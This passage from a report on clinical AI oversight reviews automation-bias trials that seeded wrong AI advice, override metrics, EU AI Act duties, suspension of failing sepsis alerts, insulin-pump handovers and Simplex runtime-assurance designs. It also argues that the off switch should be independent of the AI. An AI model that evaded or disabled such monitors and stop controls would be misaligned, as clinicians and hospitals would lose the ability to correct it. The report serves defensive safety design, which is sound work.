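The clinician at the bedside is often the only person who can stop a wrong output from affecting the patient, because an audit may not find the error until months later. To stop it, the clinician has to notice the error and needs information from outside the system, enough time, the authority to refuse the output, and a working override control.

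| Condition | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Noticing the error | The wrong score looks like any other score |
| Independent information | The clinician sees only the data that misled the model |
| Time | Staff have to respond to many alerts at once |
| Authority | A protocol or a senior colleague insists on following the output |
| A working control | The software offers no way to reject the output, or has already acted on it |

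Clinicians notice errors more easily if they know how a tool tends to fail, but they often get little training. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, notes that hospitals may introduce AI tools with minimal explanation. It compares clinicians to airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, whose job changed from flying the plane to supervising an autopilot. Pilots missed warnings and trusted the automation too much until airlines improved the training and the design.

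Independent information often comes from seeing the patient. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the researcher Ziad Obermeyer points out that a model working from medical records has no access to how a patient walks or answers questions. But clinicians can check an alert only if it is specific enough. At UC Davis Health, a sensor worn on the chest sent nurses alerts about changes in vital signs without saying what was wrong, and one nurse recalled following up on many that turned up nothing. The hospital stopped using the sensors after about a year.

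Frequent false alerts leave clinicians short of time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate each one.

### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had the information to challenge an alert but lacked the authority. According to Scientific American, the computer system at St. Rose Dominican Hospital flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervised the unit, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of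 the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Scientific American published this account in February 2026. The story seems to have first appeared in March 2025, in an Associated Press report that Euronews ran as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). In that version a doctor also intervened, but the patient then received a slow infusion of fluids. The report doesn't mention dopamine, though she may have received both.

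Both accounts seem to rest mainly on Hart's memory of an event from "a few years ago". The hospital would not comment on the case, and AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown. Details have also changed in the retelling. In *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, Halamka and Cerrato credit Hart with a remark that Mitchell made.

The alert may have been correct, since neither account says whether the woman had sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that prescribed the same treatment after every alert. A more accurate model would not have removed that danger, but an exception for dialysis patients might have. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants hospitals to protect nurses from discipline for disregarding automated advice. This would have given Hart more authority to refuse, though he would still have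 needed a doctor to order a different treatment.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice and comparing their decisions with those of clinicians who didn't receive it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient could have several of these conditions or none.

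The clinicians worked on the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of an AI model's predictions or only some of them. The second version hid predictions that were mostly wrong (about 89%) and told the clinicians that the model was deferring to their judgement. The table covers only the predictions that this version hid.

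| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points and led to unnecessary and missed treatment. Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

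Training in the use of AI doesn't reliably prevent clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

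The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (uncertainty range 8 to 20). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, which was voluntary, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

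Experience seems to help, but studies disagree about how much. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior residents chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right, but only 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. For cancers that the AI rated as low risk, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Senior residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

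*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

Differences in study design may explain why the senior residents did better. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and their readers had to interpret images. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. A senior resident could easily see that a description of an obvious cancer didn't match a low risk estimate.

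Wrong advice can also pull a clinician part of the way towards an error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with AI estimates. Researchers often measure the influence of advice as a weight, w:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they fully adopted it. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

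The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI, which made these errors larger but not more frequent.

Counting differently can produce much lower figures. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting wrong AI advice harmed pathologists' performance in only 0.2% of observations. The denominator includes observations in which the AI was right, so the figure depends on how often the AI was wrong as well as how well the pathologists resisted its errors.

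A clinician who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this possibility. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses to the doctors during about half of the consultations and ran in the background, out of their sight, during the rest.

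When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not. The AI could therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the 56%, and even that difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations, up from 62%.

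### When clinicians don't use correct advice

Clinicians can also do worse than the AI because they don't use its correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 US doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

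This doesn't prove that the doctors saw correct answers and rejected them. Some may not have consulted the model, or may have asked it vague questions. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials, published in 2025 and 2026, in which doctors did better with AI but still didn't clearly beat the AI working alone.

Breast screening, where two readers usually examine each mammogram, provides clear evidence that clinicians sometimes reject correct AI outputs. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a radiologist did the first reading, and a second radiologist reviewed it. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI, rather than a radiologist, had done that reading. The second readers seem to have been more sceptical of the AI, but this also led them to dismiss a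 small number of cancers it had correctly flagged.

Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because its threshold produced more false alarms than the second readers could correct. A hospital may therefore need to change the AI's threshold as well as train the people who review its output.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose that on each of two wards, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and staff override 10% of the outputs. Assume that overriding a wrong output always corrects the decision and overriding a correct one always makes it wrong.

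| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 40 | 180 |

Ward A's staff prevent most of the errors. Ward B's staff would have made only 100 wrong decisions if they had accepted every output. A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it may fall when the AI improves or when tired staff stop checking.

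To judge oversight, a hospital needs to know what share of wrong outputs clinicians override and what share of correct outputs they reject. It can measure the first by mixing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, with real ones and counting how many the clinicians override. This is safest with past cases or simulated patients. During live care, someone who knows about the seeded error would have to be ready to intervene before it affected treatment.

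Seeded errors should be about as frequent and as subtle as real ones. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, which could make doctors more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is usually right. The hospital also needs to seed many errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If clinicians catch 14 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

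Blinded second reads can measure both shares. Another clinician reviews a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first clinician's decision. The sample has to include accepted outputs as well as overridden ones, because reviewing only overrides would miss wrong outputs that clinicians accepted. The second reader can also be wrong, so experts may need to settle disagreements.

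*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Analysts can then count how often the AI changed a right decision to a wrong one, and the reverse. Average accuracy can hide these changes. In one experiment the review describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The AI may have changed few decisions, or it may have corrected about as many as it made wrong.

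Evidence from routine care is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors whose consultations the chatbot had supported from notes by other doctors. This suggests the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they caught its mistakes.

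### Designs that make errors easier to catch

A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own decision before they see the AI's. Clinicians then have an independent opinion to compare with the output, and the hospital has the record it needs to measure automation bias. This takes longer and may not stop people from deferring to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

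It is also unclear whether clinicians make better decisions when they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

There is stronger evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain an AI's output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They evaluated six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, with planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

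The trial doesn't show which of these cues helped. The ratings came from three other language models, which could share ChatGPT's mistakes, just as the networks that checked the brain-bleed detector sometimes shared the detector's mistakes.

Hiding doubtful outputs carries risks. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm that they understood it didn't mean this. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would leave some of them visible.

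Asking the AI for reasons has mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Compared with working without AI, accuracy was 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning, 5 points higher with a diagnosis and little or no explanation, and 2.5 points higher with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Either of the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

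Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the AI's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or no explanation. The improvement with reasoning may have come from radiologists making better use of correct advice. When they saw a ranked list of diagnoses, they followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

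A hospital can also ask clinicians to explain their decisions, which helps it investigate overrides. But if only overrides require an explanation, accepting the output becomes the easier choice. The hospital could avoid this by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where the clinician accepted the output.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider must build in suitable measures or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. They must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, and must enable the people responsible for oversight to:

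- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no similar rule for clinical AI.

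*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to a tool that reads prostate MRI scans and can rule out some cases by itself. The tool must send uncertain scans for manual review. Users must also be able to override its decisions and send a case to a radiologist, for example if the image is poor. They should record why they did so. Europe's existing device rules do not specifically require human oversight.

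Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight of a system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to start training these people well before the rules apply.

Together, the two articles cover most of what a clinician needs to override an output, but neither explicitly requires enough time to check it. They also set no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a warning and some training, but the doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. A hospital may also give the authority to override to someone other than the nurse at the bedside.

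### Is the clinician a safeguard or a scapegoat?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) argues that clinicians cannot be relied on as a failsafe. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. This lets hospitals adopt AI quickly, but it asks clinicians who are already short of time to find errors in complex systems they cannot inspect. The paper argues that it also shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

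In their example, a doctor examines a lump in a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges it harmless, but an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the lump turns out to be cancer. The doctor therefore has a reason to accept the result even when it is probably wrong. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), published in The Lancet, makes a similar argument and calls this kind of oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

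An unreliable check can still prevent many errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw mostly wrong predictions still made the correct treatment decision half the time. Far more of those decisions would have been wrong if the AI had always been followed. This supports keeping clinician review, but not treating a clinician's approval as proof that an output is safe.

Others want to give clinicians better conditions for oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say clinicians need knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical way to intervene. They want hospitals to provide these from a tool's purchase to its retirement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers document a tool's limits and validate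 its updates, hospitals test and monitor it, and clinicians interpret its output for the individual patient. This division of responsibility answers much of the BMJ argument, because a doctor would no longer be expected to detect drift or a bad update alone. If monitoring found many wrong outputs, the hospital could suspend the system instead of relying on overrides.

Others argue that human review may make decisions worse. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel expect AI alone to outperform doctors who use AI, partly because doctors will lose skill. But in a survey cited in the same article, 99% of doctors said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

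The Khoslas and Emanuel have support on written cases from the trials in which AI alone did best. But whoever writes such a case chooses which facts to include. In Henderson, the important fact was a catheter that Hart saw only when he examined the patient. An AI working alone could have considered the catheter only if someone had entered it in the record or the system could detect it some other way.

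## How is a failing system isolated, and what takes its place?

When many of a system's outputs are wrong, clinicians cannot keep overriding them one at a time, and the hospital has to limit what the system can affect. The options range from hiding one output to withdrawing the product from every hospital. A narrow restriction keeps more of the system's benefit, but it works only if staff know where the fault lies. If they don't know yet, they may need to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as they learn more.

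Hospitals assign these decisions differently. The table shows one reasonable arrangement, with rough times that assume the hospital has prepared the controls in advance.

| Step | Who decides | How fast it acts | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one output, such as an alert | The clinician responsible for the tool, with the IT team | Minutes | Staff lose correct alerts along with false ones |
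| Exclude a group of patients | The hospital's AI committee | Hours, or weeks if the manufacturer has to change the product | Excluded patients need another procedure |
| Suspend in one unit | The senior clinician on duty | Minutes | Patients who move between wards meet two procedures |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The IT team and the manufacturer | Minutes to days | The fault that the update fixed returns |
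| Suspend throughout the hospital | The chief medical officer or a named deputy | Minutes | Every unit needs its fallback at once |
| Recall | The manufacturer, or a regulator that orders it | Days to months | Every hospital that uses the product has to respond |

Even the smallest step, muting repeated alerts, can do harm. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, it left a sepsis model barely better than chance.

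Excluding a group works well when the software can easily recognise it. A hospital could stop sepsis alerts for dialysis patients, for example, but the filter would miss anyone whose dialysis was not recorded. Driverless cars are a simpler case because they can tell whether they are on a freeway. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

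To isolate a failing system, a hospital also has to find every place its output goes. A deterioration score might appear in the patient's chart and on a bed-management screen, and also feed into another model. If the hospital hid the score only in the chart, the other two uses would continue. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, its users and the person accountable for it. In an emergency, a list of each tool's connections would be just as useful.

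### Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020

The University of Michigan suspended alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The university said nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that felt "untenable".

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using Michigan's threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. The figures below are daily averages for all 24 hospitals together, in the week beginning on the day shown.

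| Days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. At the earlier rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day.

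The share of patients with an alert was a better early sign than the total. A week after the first case, the total was still within its usual range because the hospitals were emptying, but the share had begun to rise. By the second week, the total had risen only 9%, while the share had risen by more than half. A hospital that watched only the total would have had less time to prepare.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and the increase does not show that it had. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have deserved an alert. But the response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis and may not have suited patients with COVID-19, even when the alert was right. Nurses also had limited time. Michigan therefore had a reason to suspend the alerts even without knowing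 whether the model was at fault.

The earlier Michigan evaluation gives a rough idea of what patients could lose from the suspension. Over about ten and a half months in 2018 and 2019, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 17 a month. Staff might have recognised some of them anyway. The number could have been higher during the pandemic, when patients were sicker and staff were busier. Nobody has reported how patients fared during the suspension.

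Michigan might have kept some of the benefit by taking a narrower step. It could have raised the threshold, although the model would then have missed more cases. It could also have excluded patients with COVID-19, but this would have required quick test results, which were scarce in April 2020.

### Handing an infusion pump back to a nurse

A hospital can turn off a sepsis alert without immediately changing any patient's treatment, but a device that delivers treatment needs a more careful handover. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* gives guidance for AI that manages part of a patient's care alone, such as insulin infusion. It warns that clinicians who no longer make the routine decisions can lose track of the patient's condition. If the AI stops suddenly, whoever takes over may not know what it has been doing.

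AI-controlled infusion pumps are still mostly a design problem for hospitals. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to patient records, but more than 70% of hospital patients receive infusions. Malfunctions could therefore harm many patients if AI control became common.

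Under York's framework, each hospital sets its own numbers. The table applies the framework to a hypothetical pump whose AI adjusts an intensive care patient's insulin.

| What the hospital defines | Hypothetical pump |
|---|---|
| Soft limit, which the AI may cross but which warns of a coming handover | 4 units of insulin an hour |
| Hard limit, which the AI must never cross | 6 units an hour |
| Transfer state, meaning what the AI does while a clinician takes over | It holds the insulin rate steady for at most 5 minutes |
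| Safe state, meaning what the AI does after it has given up control | It calculates doses in the background but cannot change the pump |
| Re-engagement criteria | Staff have found the cause, glucose has been stable for two hours and a doctor agrees |
| Audit log | Recent glucose readings, doses, feeding and the reason for the handover |

The hardest choice is the transfer state, for which York lists three options: the AI can carry on working, hold its output steady, or return to the last output known to be good. Carrying on is dangerous if the AI itself is faulty. Holding the rate steady is safe only if the current rate suits the patient, and an earlier rate may no longer suit a patient whose condition has changed.

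The time limit matters for the same reason. If a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute because the insulin rate is too high, it will reach 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 20 minutes. A nurse who takes over after 5 minutes still has some time to act. If the transfer took half an hour, glucose might fall to 50. The time limit has to be well under 20 minutes because insulin already in the body keeps working after the infusion stops. If no nurse responds within 5 minutes, the pump has to move to a safe setting by itself.

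The log should give the nurse at the bedside a short summary of the last few hours that can be understood quickly, although a complete technical record would be useful to an investigator. York asks for the clinical measurements, surrounding conditions and system settings that influenced the AI.

York describes two safe states for the AI. It can switch off and play no further part in the patient's care, or it can stay in "hot standby", ready to take control again. Hot standby makes it easier to return control to the AI and lets staff compare its proposed doses with their own, but it requires a reliable barrier between the AI and the pump.

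### When "off" is dangerous

Switching off the AI need not stop the pump, which can keep running at a rate the nurse has chosen. Whether the pump can also be stopped safely depends on the drug and the patient. If a painkiller pump stops, the patient may be in pain, but the pump cannot give an overdose. A person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, and several hours without it can be life-threatening. A patient who depends on a drug to maintain blood pressure may be in danger within minutes.

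The safe state for a failing system depends on what the system controls. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a car can usually stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. The aircraft's safe state might be flying in a circle, and a spacecraft's might be a safe orbit. For a medical device, the equivalent may be a modest dose that a doctor has chosen in advance for that patient.

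A software fault in the Philips Lumify, a portable ultrasound scanner whose probe plugs into a phone or tablet, shows the harm that a lockout can do, although the software is not AI. The app may fail to recognise a registered probe and demand a new registration without warning, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026). Users cannot scan until they register the probe again, which requires Wi-Fi or a mobile signal.

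Crews in ambulances, in aircraft and at remote sites are the most likely to have no signal, and they may have no other scanner. By 29 September 2026, Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths associated with the problem. The reports do not establish how many of these patients a working scanner would have saved, but they show why a device should not need a network connection to become usable again, especially if people rely on it outside hospitals.

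The Lumify case also shows that a recall can leave a device in use. Philips wrote to customers recommending updated instructions for all Lumify systems, and the FDA published an alert about it. The scanners stayed available to people who had no alternative, but updated instructions do not repair the app. A recall of an AI device could mean a warning, a software update or limits on its use instead of a withdrawal.

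Recalls, like incident reports, are a poor guide to how often AI devices malfunction, because a company soon hears about a scanner that stops working but may never hear about model errors that users don't notice.

### A simple controller that takes over

Some machines avoid an abrupt stop by keeping a simpler controller ready. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects that the machine is close to leaving safe limits, it gives control to a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly.

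Lui Sha, who developed the idea, explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. A fast program that nobody has been able to verify sorts the list first. A small checker confirms that the list is in order and prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing any items. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the user can benefit from the fast program without having to trust it.

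A medical device is harder to check, because nobody can tell immediately whether a dose was the best one. The monitor can more easily check whether the simple controller could still keep the patient safe after that dose. If so, it allows the dose. Sha applies similar reasoning to pumps that let patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Engineers cannot verify the patient's decisions, so they have to make the whole system safe whatever the patient does.

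The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex and gives better control over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the older rules can handle.

The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the danger itself. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall. The car can still stop in time if

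d ≥ v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the hardest braking the car can manage. At 20 metres a second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall has not hit anything, but a crash is already unavoidable. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes at more than 40 metres, with some distance added for its own reaction time.

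An automatic system of this kind, which the US Air Force had started installing in 2014, saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. The pilot fainted during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, who was flying another aircraft, told the student three times by radio to recover. The system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" in this case was a person, and an alarm alone would not have helped because the pilot was unconscious.

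Hobbs and colleagues see a particular advantage for AI, since engineers who have verified the monitor and the simple controller don't have to repeat that work every time the complex controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise proposes Simplex to protect systems with learned parts during use, because testing before launch cannot cover everything they will meet.

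However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers have described the machine. The braking formula, for example, gives the wrong distance on ice. Patients vary much more than cars do, and the same dose of insulin can have very different effects on two people.

### A fallback that made glucose control worse

A simulation of diabetes treatment shows why a hospital should test the fallback as carefully as the AI. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight methods to train controllers that recommend insulin and meals. They trained each controller on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others. Their main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

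Seven of the eight methods did well on the training patient, with 83% to 89% of time in range, but their time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients. The eighth did badly on both the training patient and the new ones.

Kwon and colleagues then added a fixed-rule takeover modelled on pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low. The takeover often controlled glucose worse than the AI alone. Each rule seemed reasonable by itself, but together they made the patient's glucose unstable. Large insulin corrections for high glucose pushed it too low, the rules then recommended food, and glucose swung back up.

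A predictive takeover usually worked better. It forecast glucose for each dose the AI was considering and discouraged doses that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast is no more than 10 too high in 95% of cases, any dose the takeover permits has at least a 95% chance of leaving glucose at or above 70. If glucose had already fallen below 60, a fixed rule blocked all insulin and called for carbohydrate.

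In simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, the predictive takeover raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight controllers and made almost no difference for the other two. In those with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, it raised time in range for all eight, by 2 to 14 points. But in patients without a pump, it made glucose noticeably more variable under three of the controllers. Fixed rules could do better than the predictive takeover when the AI was very poor, because the takeover worked by adjusting the AI's own choices.

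The better fallback relied on a second learned model, which is harder to verify than a few fixed rules and can itself drift. The authors warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make its forecasts wrong. A hospital would also need evidence from real patients before relying on either fallback.

Engineers must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the machine is within safe limits. This keeps interruptions short, but control may pass back and forth if the fault persists. A "latched" system keeps the simple controller in control until the machine meets a set condition. York's re-engagement criteria serve the same purpose for a pump. A latched design seems safer when nobody yet knows why the AI left its limits.

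Runtime assurance suits devices that act on something measurable, such as glucose or speed. It is much less useful for a sepsis score, because a monitor cannot determine from one score whether the patient has sepsis. A hospital therefore has to rely on slower checks of calibration and accuracy.

### Why the stop control must be separate

A stop control can fail when it is needed if it depends on the system it is meant to stop. If the only switch is on a settings page inside the AI product, staff cannot use it when the product freezes. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex part of a system cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. He suggests putting the simple controller on its own chip, where a fault in the main operating system cannot affect it.

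A second copy of the same software offers little protection. If two programs each failed on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, both would fail on only one input in 10,000. Two identical copies fail on the same inputs, so both would fail on one in 100. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where faults shared by every copy of the software are the main concern and different designs are the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and favours different algorithms or sensors.

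The monitor should also have some information of its own. If the AI and the monitor read the same faulty glucose sensor, both may conclude that a dangerous dose is safe. A second sensor or an occasional blood test could reveal the error, but either adds cost, and a second sensor also has to be maintained.

For a risk score or an image reader, the hospital can put the off switch where the product connects to the patient record. The hospital can then block the outputs even if the vendor's software is faulty or the vendor does not respond. An AI system that can change settings or run commands should have no access to this switch. Staff also need a way to confirm that the outputs have stopped, because an old score may stay on the screen even when the switch appears to have worked.

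The fallback needs similar independence. *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a copy of the patient record at a US health system that staff can read when the main record or the hospital network is down. The copy runs in a separate environment, and clinicians can reach it from a phone over the mobile network. It would give staff the information they need to work without an AI tool, though it does not replace the tool itself. Because the copy takes its data from the main record, it would still contain any errors that entered the record before the failure.

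### Who may switch a system off, and who may bring it back

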